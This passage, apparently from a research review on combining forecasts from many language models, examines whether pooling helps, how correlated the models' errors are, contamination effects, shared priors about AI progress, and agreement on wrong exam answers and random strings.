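Both methods beat every individual model. Douven credits this to differences in the models' errors. The regression tended to give more weight to models whose errors were less like the others', but not to the more accurate models. The rank correlation between weight and error dissimilarity was 0.48, just short of the usual threshold for significance with 15 models. Nine models got negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

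This is good evidence that the forecasts held information that the simple mean lost. But most of the improvement in the Brier score, from 0.313 to 0.241, could have come from answering 50% to every question, which would have achieved 0.063 of the 0.072 gain. The models were badly overconfident, and a method that learns to make less confident forecasts will score much better even if it has little information about the world.

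The same is true of a simple formula that Douven extracted from the neural network. The formula subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference into a forecast. It scored 0.243 on the clean questions, which Douven takes as a strong sign that a few complementary error patterns explain the benefit. But its forecasts can only range from 27% to 73%, so it would have avoided the worst mistakes in any case. Douven also derived it from a data set that included about half of the clean questions.

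The study's most useful result may be the one about contamination. On the first 208 questions, most of which resolved before the newest models' cutoffs, a pool of five small models that run on a local computer had a Brier score 35.8% higher, and so worse, than a pool of ten large commercial models. On the uncontaminated questions the gap was only 8.9%, almost entirely because the large models' score rose from 0.254 to 0.312 while the small models' score stayed about the same. Much of the large models' apparent forecasting skill had been knowledge of what happened, and someone who saw them agree on the older questions might have mistaken that agreement for foresight.

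Access to news makes far more difference than pooling did here. Alur and colleagues ran their system on 64 live markets with and without search. With search its Brier score was 0.100, slightly better than the market's 0.111, and without search it was 0.361. Douven's models also had no search. Their forecasts could draw only on training, and averaging 15 sets of forecasts did not make up for the missing evidence.

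### The value of a model that errs differently

Aitchison and colleagues studied which models to use when an ensemble is limited to five forecasts per question. They work for Mantic, a British company that sells AI forecasts. They tested five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and gave every model the results of a news search. Four were standard models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5), and the fifth was gpt-oss-120b, an open model with extra training on forecasting questions.

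They tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the five models, with no more than three from any one of them. The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. They then measured how many points the best team would lose if it had to do without a given model, on a scale where 0 is the score for always answering 50% and 100 is perfect foresight:

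- Without Grok 4, it would lose about 1.7 points.
- Without the specially trained model, it would lose about 0.6.
- Without GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, it would lose less than 0.1.

Grok ranked third in accuracy when each model forecast alone, but it was the hardest to replace in the ensemble because its forecasts were the least like the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini were good forecasters, but either could replace the other.

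This fits the identity from the previous section, in which disagreement among the members reduces the error of their average. But the rule of three forecasts per model meant that the best team had to be a mixture, whatever the data. Aitchison and colleagues also picked the best team on the same questions they used to score it, which inflates the winner's score, and they give no confidence intervals. They say the ranking of the contributions is more reliable than their sizes. Mantic also has an interest in a result that puts its own specially trained model in the best team.

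A separate comparison in the same study allowed a single model to win. Mixing GPT-5 and Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7 points. So mixing does seem to help, provided that the models' training differs enough.

The best evidence for combining unlike sources comes from Alur and colleagues, who tested their AI system on 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market. The system scored 0.126, worse than the market price at 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI forecast, scored 0.106, better than either alone, so the AI forecast added information that the traders had missed.

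### Where pooling adds little

Models can agree too closely for pooling to matter, as they did when forecasting football. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), seven models from different developers gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss before each of the 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. The average correlation between two models' forecasts was 0.943.

Averaging the seven models' forecasts improved on a typical member by only 0.0047 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. The average did not differ significantly from any of the seven models. Letting the models search the web for evidence improved their scores by about 0.023, nearly five times as much.

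Pooling models brought no clear gain in forecasts about new businesses. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested models on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each model compared every pair of projects, and these comparisons were used to rank the projects by expected funds. The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the final outcome. Combining the three best models gave a lower correlation, as did combining all 20. One pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, reached 0.77, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

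Csaszar and colleagues conclude that choosing the best model beats simple averaging for this task. That is true in hindsight, but nobody knew beforehand which model would be best. When they repeated the exercise with 26 other projects, the models' ranking correlated only about 0.54 with their ranking in the first round. Someone who had to pick one model in advance might well have picked a weaker one. A pool would probably look better when compared with the average model, which scored about 0.51 in the first round.

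Repeated forecasts from one system show how quickly the benefit runs out. Alur and colleagues found that accuracy improved sharply between one forecast and five, and only modestly from there to 15. They also compared several ways to combine ten forecasts of the same event, using questions from ForecastBench:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast, picked at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
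| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| A model reads all ten and gives its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| A model searches for facts to settle the disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten, then moved away from 50% | 0.1076 |

A model that only read the ten forecasts did worse than their plain average, apparently because it gave outliers too much weight. When it could also look up the disputed points, it did better than the average. Averaging makes no use of these disagreements, but here they helped the model find where to look for more evidence.

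The last row is the most relevant here. Alur and colleagues found that their system's forecasts were too cautious, and they suspect that training on human feedback was the cause. They corrected this by raising the odds to the power of 1.73, which turns a forecast of 70% into one of 81%. This improved the forecasts more than averaging ten of them had. Averaging could not have corrected the caution, because all ten forecasts came from the same system and shared that bias.

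On Metaculus, too, adding bots to a team soon stopped improving its score. On questions from spring 2026, the top bot scored 4.5 points below the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below them. The differences among these small teams were too small to distinguish from noise. Larger teams, which included weaker bots, did worse. The bots were less varied than their many different makers would suggest. In a survey after the tournament, the ten highest-placed respondents outside Metaculus all reported using a recent GPT-5 model for their final forecasts.

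In its review of the evidence, Metaculus recommends combining three to seven runs from different model families. That seems about right, because the larger pools added little.

### Accurate ensembles with few independent views

An ensemble can score well without containing many independent opinions. The football models are the clearest case. With web search, the best of them scored 0.497 on forecasts made two hours before kickoff, close to the bookmakers' 0.498, and all seven models nearly always gave similar forecasts. Almost all of the ensemble's accuracy came from the skill of its members rather than from the differences between them.

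When seven such models all give France a 60% chance of winning, the reason to trust the figure is that similar forecasts have been accurate in the past. A single model with the same record would deserve nearly as much trust.

High correlation between forecasts is not a fault in itself. Two excellent forecasters would both favour a strong team over a weak one, so their forecasts would move together from match to match. Finding out whether models make the same mistakes requires comparing their errors, as Spiro does.

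The football study also doesn't show why the models agreed. They may have learned the same things about the teams in training. When they searched, they may have found the same injury reports or the same betting odds. With search switched on, the share of their explanations that mentioned markets or odds rose by 60 percentage points. If all seven models copy the bookmakers, each will be about as accurate as the bookmakers, which is fine for a practical forecast, but their forecasts will be worth very little as separate opinions on the match.

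In the tests by Aitchison and by Alur, the forecaster that improved a pool the most was not the most accurate one, so anyone choosing a panel from a leaderboard of individual scores would have missed it.

### From settled forecasts to open questions

It is unclear how much of this carries over to questions that stay open, because the tests mostly cover short periods. The Metaculus Cup runs for four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known outcomes skew toward the shortest horizons. Some forecasters think people still do better than AI over periods of years, but as the Hindustan Times says, good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this rigorously.

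Longer tests would help only in part, because a tournament question also needs a deadline and a rule for what counts as yes. Kauk's question about human extinction has no deadline, so a tournament could not include it.

A shared prior can also help in forecasting. In the spring 2026 tournament on Metaculus, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved to no. In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus reminded them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This encouraged all those bots to expect little change, which was good advice on this type of question. We know that because thousands of similar questions have resolved, whereas an open question has no such record to check the advice against.

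Most of the methods that improved on simple averaging also needed known outcomes. Douven's regression learned its weights from 160 settled questions, and Aitchison and colleagues found that Grok was valuable by scoring the teams with and without it. Alur's model that searched for facts did not need outcomes, but a search can settle a disagreement only if the facts are available. Outcomes are needed even to know which way to adjust the forecasts. Alur's were too close to 50%, while those of Douven's models, which had no access to news, would have done better closer to it.

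Applying weights or corrections from settled forecasts to an open question assumes that models err about human extinction in much the same way as they err about elections and share prices. That might be true, but there is no obvious reason to expect it. Results vary even among forecasts, since Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found a set of forecasting questions on which pooling stayed at chance.

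## How far the errors of forecasting models are shared

To find out how far models make the same mistakes, Spiro compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025, and at least 20 people had forecast each one. The models saw only a question's title and background description, and had to reply with only a number.

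Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. A model that gives an event a 70% chance has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it does not. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and Gemini's correlated at about 0.75 with each of theirs. The average correlation was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". By the standard formula, they would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent models.

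All three models also gave yes too high a probability, on average by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. An average bias doesn't affect correlation, so this is separate evidence of a shared error. It's also too large to be luck, which would typically shift the average over 568 questions by only about one point.

Some of the models may have learned the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were right with more than 95% confidence. This removed 154 questions, and the average correlation on the rest was 0.78. The check offers limited reassurance because all three errors were close to zero on the flagged questions, and dropping such points barely changes a correlation whether or not anything leaked. It also misses questions whose outcomes only one or two of the models had learned, and those leaks would make the models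 look less alike than they are.

### The error that every forecaster shares

A bigger problem with the 0.77 is outcome noise, the part of a forecast's error that comes from chance in the event itself. This noise is the same for every forecaster, so it makes their errors correlate even if they have nothing else in common. For example, if two forecasters both give 10% to an event that really has a 10% chance, and it happens, both have an error of −0.9, though neither made a mistake.

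A worked example shows how large the effect can be. If an event has probability p, the variance of its outcome is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.10 for an event with an 11% or 89% chance. Suppose that the outcome variance averages 0.10 over a set of questions. Two forecasters each report the true probability plus some noise of their own, which averages zero, has a standard deviation of 0.17 and is independent of everything else. Each forecaster's error then has a variance of 0.10 + 0.17², or about 0.129. The outcome is all that the two errors share, so their covariance is 0.10:

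error correlation = 0.10 ÷ 0.129 ≈ 0.78

These two forecasters have no common bias or shared prior, yet their errors correlate as strongly as those of Spiro's models. Changing the amount of private noise gives an even odder result:

| Standard deviation of each forecaster's own noise | Error correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 |

The correlation rises as the forecasters get better, because a smaller share of each one's error is unique to it. If someone repeated Spiro's test on today's much stronger systems and found a correlation of 0.9, improvement alone could explain it.

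Spiro's tables allow a rough estimate of how much of the 0.77 is outcome noise. The pooled forecast of Metaculus users had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. If nobody could have done better, all of that 0.084 is outcome noise. The variance of the models' errors, which is their Brier score minus the square of their average lean, was about 0.16. Outcome noise alone would then produce a correlation of about 0.5 (0.084 ÷ 0.16).

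That estimate depends on some assumptions. The community surely made mistakes of its own, so the true noise is below 0.084, which by itself would make the 0.5 too high. But the community had news that the models lacked, and Spiro does not say how close to each question's resolution the community's forecast was taken. Outcomes look less random shortly before they happen, so the models may have faced more noise. The calculation also assumes that the models' mistakes are unrelated to the outcomes, which isn't true where outcomes leaked.

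Under the same assumptions, subtracting 0.084 from both the variance and the covariance of the models' errors leaves a correlation of about 0.5. So the models seem to share a good deal of avoidable error, but they are not close to being a single forecaster.

Spiro's figures imply that averaging the three models' forecasts would have improved accuracy. Two models' forecasts for the same question typically differed by 25 to 30 percentage points. Given that spread, the identity that links error to diversity implies a Brier score of about 0.15 for the plain average of all three, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of them, and about 0.18 for each of the other two. Some of this gain may come from leaks that affected one model and not the others.

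Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. That range seems unlikely to come from comparable questions. People share outcome noise too, and if it contributes 0.084 to the covariance of any two people's errors, a correlation of 0.3 requires each person to have an error variance of 0.28, which is worse than answering 50% every time. A correlation of 0.1 requires a variance of 0.84, close to the worst possible Brier score of 1. Such low correlations are more plausible for estimates of fixed quantities, such as the weight of an ox, where chance plays no part in the answer. The comparison therefore does not establish Spiro's claim that the models' errors are three to five times as correlated as people's.

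### Did the models' errors spread to people?

Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. One study took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched on November 30, 2022, and compared the last community forecast before November with the first one after February 1, 2023. The community forecasts had moved slightly towards what the language models would later predict, with a correlation of 0.20. However, they had also moved towards the truth, as expected when news comes in.

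After allowing for that, the models' separate pull was 0.023, which means a gap of 100 points between model and community was associated with a shift of 2.3 points. The 95% interval ran from −0.027 to 0.073, so the data are compatible both with no influence and with an influence larger than that of the actual outcome, whose pull was 0.061. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found, and Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would be needed. February 2023 was also very early to look for such an influence, since ChatGPT had been public for only two months. Metaculus users were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

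The other study compared human and model biases by topic. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, people and models overestimated the chance of a yes on largely the same topics. On technology, for example, both overestimated it by about 25 points. The correlation between their biases across topics was 0.87 for these questions and −0.28 for questions that resolved later. Spiro infers that the models had inherited human biases from their training text rather than developing new ones.

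The evidence for this explanation is thin, though it is plausible. There were only five topics, and the technology figure is based on 16 questions before ChatGPT and 8 after. Without technology, the pre-ChatGPT correlation falls to about 0.55. By Spiro's own test, the drop after ChatGPT could easily be chance. Outcome noise is also a problem, because if unusually few of those 16 technology events happened, people and models would both look too ready to say yes, whatever their actual biases.

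### Missing information and shared priors

Even avoidable errors can have different causes. Suppose two models both give a treaty a 20% chance of being signed, and the governments sign it after a private phone call between ministers. If one in five such treaties gets signed, 20% was the best estimate for anyone who didn't know about the call. The models had a sensible prior and lacked the same fact. A forecaster who knew about the call could have given a more accurate estimate, but would have had no reason to criticize the models' reasoning.

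A bad shared prior would make the models systematically wrong across many questions. For example, governments might sign half of the treaties to which the models gave a 20% chance. In Spiro's data, the models seem to make this kind of error by leaning towards yes. When they gave probabilities near 50%, the events generally happened less than half the time. Missing information alone would not cause that, because a forecaster who knows little can still be well calibrated.

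A second model is of little use to someone consulting a panel, whether the models lack the same fact or share a bad prior. News or a web search can supply the missing fact, but a bad prior needs a correction based on past results, and may remain after a search that turns up little evidence.

Several measures would tell us more than the raw error correlation:

- **Distance from a strong forecast.** Researchers could subtract a good reference forecast, such as the price in a busy prediction market, instead of the outcome. The reference's own mistakes would still affect every model's result, but they should be much smaller than the luck in the outcomes.
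- **People on the same questions.** Comparing models with individual human forecasters of similar accuracy, on the same day and with the same information, would give the human baseline that Spiro's study lacks.
- **The gain from averaging.** This depends on the differences between forecasts, and the outcome cancels out when one forecast is subtracted from another.

Data that could be used to study shared errors are starting to appear. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch), along with the systems' reasoning. The reasoning could help show whether matching errors came from missing the same fact or starting with the same assumption.

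### A common miss: the speed of AI progress

The best-documented recent case of forecasters erring in the same direction is about AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, was too slow as well:

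| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluator METR | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
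| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The most striking miss was in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and mathematicians had since solved one. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. In June 2026, the 17 people who had answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, although their question also required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

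The AI forecasters seem to have done no better. According to an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

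This is good evidence that people of very different backgrounds made the same mistake. The evidence about AI forecasters is weaker, because the essay gives a single figure for humans and AI together. An AI system that searches the web may also have read the human forecasts, so the two groups may not have made the mistake independently.

Some forecasts were also low for reasons that had little to do with AI. In the late summer of 2025, LEAP (2025), a forecasting panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters when AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explained his answers in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave only 2% for 2027 because a problem counted as solved only once the Clay Institute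 recognized the solution, which it does no sooner than two years after publication. A proof from September 2026 cannot meet that condition by the end of 2027. Mayland's 2% may therefore turn out to be a good forecast, and it would be wrong to count it as a miss.

For 2030, where the waiting period matters less, the experts' median was 20.4% and the superforecasters' was 20.5%. Mayland gave 40%. Anyone who took the agreement between the two medians as confirmation would have been badly misled about how close AI was.

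### The choice of a reference class

Good forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the one at hand. They count how often the event happened in those cases and then adjust for whatever is special about the present one. But any case belongs to many classes, and the event's frequency can differ greatly between them.

For the Millennium problems, the interviewer suggested a rate of one solution in the 25 years since 2000, or 4% a year. Mayland objected that the problems are much older than the prize, and put their average age at roughly 100 years. One solution in about 700 problem-years gives a combined rate of a little under 1% a year for the remaining six. Both rates are based on what human mathematicians achieved. A forecaster who started instead from AI's rapidly rising scores on mathematics benchmarks would expect a solution much sooner.

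These forecasters could all know the same facts and still start from different reference classes, because the facts don't settle which one to use. The choice of reference class therefore acts as a prior. If everyone starts from the history of mathematics, they will all agree on low probabilities, even if they work separately and adjust carefully.

AI forecasters are likely to follow the same custom. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, argues that their great advantage over people is that they can ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates. That helps on most questions, but according to Astral Codex Ten, some forecasting experts suspect that questions about AI are an exception, where the usual winning strategy does worse than reasoning from a big idea. That idea is scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as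 developers add data and computing power.

Todd's account of his own misses fits this. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would continue. Todd's forecasts were often about halfway between the faster and slower trends, and the faster one continued. He also misjudged the shape of the benchmark curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

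Such a prior is hard to correct by instruction. Astral Codex Ten asked researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute what would happen if a user told an AI forecaster to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress. They replied that the AI would raise its estimates on every question about AI without really working out what those views imply.

A lack of information may also explain part of the error. Company leaders, who could see unreleased models, came closest, but they also had a commercial reason to be optimistic, so their success doesn't prove that they knew more. The biggest influence on Mayland's 40% was a public statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. A rival company solved one about 20 months later. Mayland thought that forecasters who never saw the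 statement would have reached a very different number.

### How much one miss can show

A forecaster who gives events a 5% chance should see about one in twenty of them happen. Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that the long list of misses may not need explaining, because all AI capabilities rise and fall together. On this view, if progress in general is faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low because of the same error.

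Suppose one forecasting method gave a 5% chance that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved in 2026, and a rival method gave 30%. The solution then favours the rival by 6 to 1. Someone who had trusted the first method by 10 to 1, because of its record on elections and wars, should still trust it by 10 to 6. Adding the benchmark results as if they were independent would quickly reverse that, but it would repeat the mistake of counting matching answers from similar models as separate evidence.

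The direction of the error has also varied by measure. In an earlier Metaculus tournament, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in research publications, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, the median was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where the median was 20 points too low. Todd adds that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by now.

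The case against the base-rate method in general is weak, and the case that forecasters persistently underestimate AI is only moderately strong. According to Astral Codex Ten, their forecasts have been too slow every year, which would be hard to attribute to luck, but Epoch's results for 2025 are much milder.

However, the reply does not justify trusting agreement. If the misses count as a single miss because all the forecasts depended on the same view of AI progress, then the forecasts also count as a single forecast. A second forecaster who held that view could not have warned anyone of the error, whether the view was unreasonable or merely unlucky.

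The same view can affect forecasts that don't appear to be about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two AI systems whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch gave 7%, Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave between 5% and 10%. FutureSearch explained that halving colds in 14 years would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". If the other two forecasters also assumed that AI won't speed up medicine that much, and it does, all three estimates will have been too low for the same reason.

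## Agreement on wrong answers and on questions with no answer

Forecasting errors are hard to compare because luck in the outcome affects every forecaster alike. Exam questions avoid this problem because their answers are already fixed. When two models miss the same question, researchers can check whether they gave the same wrong answer, and knowing the truth can't explain a match. The same reasoning applies even more clearly to prompts with no right answer.

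Exams also show how often models agree on a false answer. Nobody can observe this part of the consensus ratio on an open question.

Knowledge can explain some agreement on answers marked wrong. If two students can each rule out the same two of four options, and both still get the question wrong, they must have picked the same option, so their agreement is partly a result of what they know. The answer key can also be wrong, in which case models that agree on a "wrong" answer may all be right.

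### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models choose the same wrong answer, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

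These baselines assume that all wrong options are equally attractive. Suppose instead that one wrong option on each Helm question draws three-quarters of all errors and the other two split the rest. Two models that err independently would then agree 59% of the time when both are wrong. A shared tendency to choose the same wrong options could therefore explain the 60% without any other link between models. People may well have that tendency too, but Kim and colleagues did not compare models with people on these questions. They acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

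This offers little reassurance to someone relying on a panel of models, because a tempting option makes their agreement misleading whether it tempts them because of shared training or because a clever examiner wrote it.

More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average had an agreement rate about 5.5 percentage points higher, while coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. Kim and colleagues mention that partial knowledge could explain some of this, since better models can dismiss the clearly wrong options, leaving the right answer and the tempting wrong one. The trend therefore doesn't prove that stronger models have more similar priors.

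The Google model text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, far more than any such trend would predict. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models.

Multiple-choice questions limit the number of possible wrong answers, so mathematics problems with free-form answers are a fairer test of the "many ways to be wrong" calculation. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked at problems from MATH, a standard set. Careless mistakes would almost never coincide, but on 53% of the questions that more than one model got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer.

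### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without web access on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help.

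That claim is too strong, because nobody knew in advance which model would be best, as with the Kickstarter forecasts, and the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. But the models' errors clearly overlapped. The average model was right on about 75% of the questions, and a majority of 15 independent models with that accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time.

Manrique and colleagues also infer that the group collectively "knows" the answer, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. However, if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right 98.7% of the time, so the figure is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

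On this test, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all 15 were wrong on five, so a unanimous answer was correct at least 95% of the time. The five questions they all missed were unusual. Two had "both" or "none" as the correct option, one depended on a document that the models never saw, and one was ambiguous. The fifth asked at what point criminal law begins to protect life, which Manrique and colleagues class as contested doctrine. It is the closest of the five to an underdetermined question, and the models may have taken the other side of a legal dispute rather than made an error.

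The rate of false consensus can be low on a test where models know most of the answers, but we can't infer from this the rate on questions where nobody knows the answer.

### Five ways to count the votes

A majority vote ignores how sure each voter is, and there are cleverer rules. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether any of them could find the truth when nobody is able to check the answers. They asked five open models, of very different sizes, the same yes-or-no questions 25 times each, which gave 125 votes per question. They then pooled the votes in five ways:

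- take the majority answer
- take the single most confident answer
- weight each vote by the model's stated confidence
- weight each vote by how popular the model expected it to be
- take the "surprisingly popular" answer, explained below

The four question sets were general facts, common sense, expert-level academic problems and forecasts of events after the models' training. No rule was consistently better than a single answer. On the forecasts, every rule performed at chance, and each model's majority vote was right between 45% and 54% of the time.

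The forecasting result is weaker evidence against majority voting than it seems, because single answers were also at chance and the models may have had no knowledge for a vote to bring out. With 100 questions, the test could also have missed a real gain of several points. On the factual questions, where the models had more knowledge to draw on, one model improved from 74% for single answers to 80% for its majority vote, although the uncertainty was about eight points either way. None of the other four improved by more than about two points.

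On the common-sense questions, GPT-oss-120B was right in 65% of its single answers but only 41% of its majority votes. For both figures to be true, it must have been right about 40% of the time even on questions where its majority answer was wrong. Votes that close should often flip with new samples. Yet on this set, adjusting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, changed the models' most common answer in only 1.5% of cases. A difference in prompts or scoring seems a more likely explanation for the gap than voting itself.

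The academic questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, which excluded questions that leading models could answer. Only 35 of them suited a yes-or-no format, and single answers were right 10% to 28% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that a crowd of models can be wrong together almost every time. But it is little evidence of how often that happens, because the questions were selected to be hard for models.

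Two more findings help explain why the cleverer rules failed. The models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at predicting whether an answer was right. Their stated confidence also rose with agreement about as much as with accuracy, so weighting by confidence mostly gave more weight to the popular answer.

*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the conference version, suggests in its lay summary using agreement as a warning sign that a question needs extra checking. Agreement alone would be a poor warning sign on a test like the Colombian one, where nearly all the unanimous answers were right. It would be more useful combined with some indication that the question is hard or the evidence is thin.

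### The "surprisingly popular" rule

Prelec, Seung and McCoy published this rule in 2017 as a way to find the truth when most people are wrong. It has three steps:

1. Ask everyone for an answer.
2. Ask everyone what share of the group will give each answer.
3. Choose the answer that is more popular than the group predicted.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% of the group to agree with them. The other 20% know the capital is Harrisburg but also know most people will get it wrong, so they predict 80% for yes. The average prediction is 92% for yes and 8% for no. Since 20% actually say no, "no" is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it.

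The method works because the informed minority knows both the right answer and the mistake others will make. If nobody is informed and 70% say yes out of habit, the rule picks no when people predict on average that 80% will say yes, and yes when they predict 60%. Its choice then depends entirely on how well people guess one another's habits, not on which answer is right.

On an underdetermined question, no minority can know the answer. A few models might still interpret weak evidence better than the rest, but they would also have to predict that the others would misinterpret it. With repeated samples from one model, it is hard to see which samples could be the informed minority.

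The test results are harder to interpret than the theory. On Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take this as a sign that the surprisingly popular rule can point away from the truth. But pooled accuracy on these questions was as low as 5.7%, and reversing a majority that is wrong that often would be right about 94% of the time. They also write in an appendix that the rule gave large gains on this exam, which contradicts their main text and their table, where it scored between 8% and 29%.

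### Answers to random strings

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested models on questions with no correct answer. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each one to the models, and told them to choose A, B, C or D. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance, given how often each model chooses each answer, and 1 when they always agree. Several pairs of models scored clearly above zero, and the highest score was 0.35.

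For two models that use each letter equally often, a kappa of 0.35 means giving the same answer to 51% of the strings instead of the 25% expected by chance. A shared bias towards one letter can't explain this. If two models both answer B 70% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time, they will agree on 52% of strings by chance, and their kappa will be 0. Kappa rises above 0 only if something that varies from string to string pushes both models towards the same letter.

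Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the agreement to similar inductive biases, meaning tendencies in how models generalize from what they have learned. That may be right, but there are simpler possibilities:

- **Letters in the string.** If the characters come from the 94 visible ones on a standard keyboard, about three-quarters of the strings contain a capital A, B, C or D. Two models that tend to repeat a letter they have just seen would often agree.
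- **Family resemblance.** The five models include two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba's Qwen series. Siblings probably split strings into tokens in the same way and share much of their training, so the highest kappa may not be typical of unrelated models.
- **Shared random numbers.** If the testing software fed the same random draws to two models, it could push both towards the same letter.

The first two can be real features of the models, although copying a visible letter is a much shallower habit than sharing a view of the world. The third would be an artifact of the test.

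Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together, and found that the test setup can create them by accident. When every question in a run had the same random seed (the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws), a draw that favored B on one question favored it on the others too. Questions with B as the correct answer then came out right together, though no knowledge connected them. Using the same worked examples at the top of every prompt in a run also created groups. In 12 runs with a separate seed for each answer, Ali found no such groups, although the test could have missed small ones.

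A shared seed can't fully explain the random-string result, because the pattern was similar at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most probable answer and the seed has no effect. The remaining explanation is how the models respond to the string itself.

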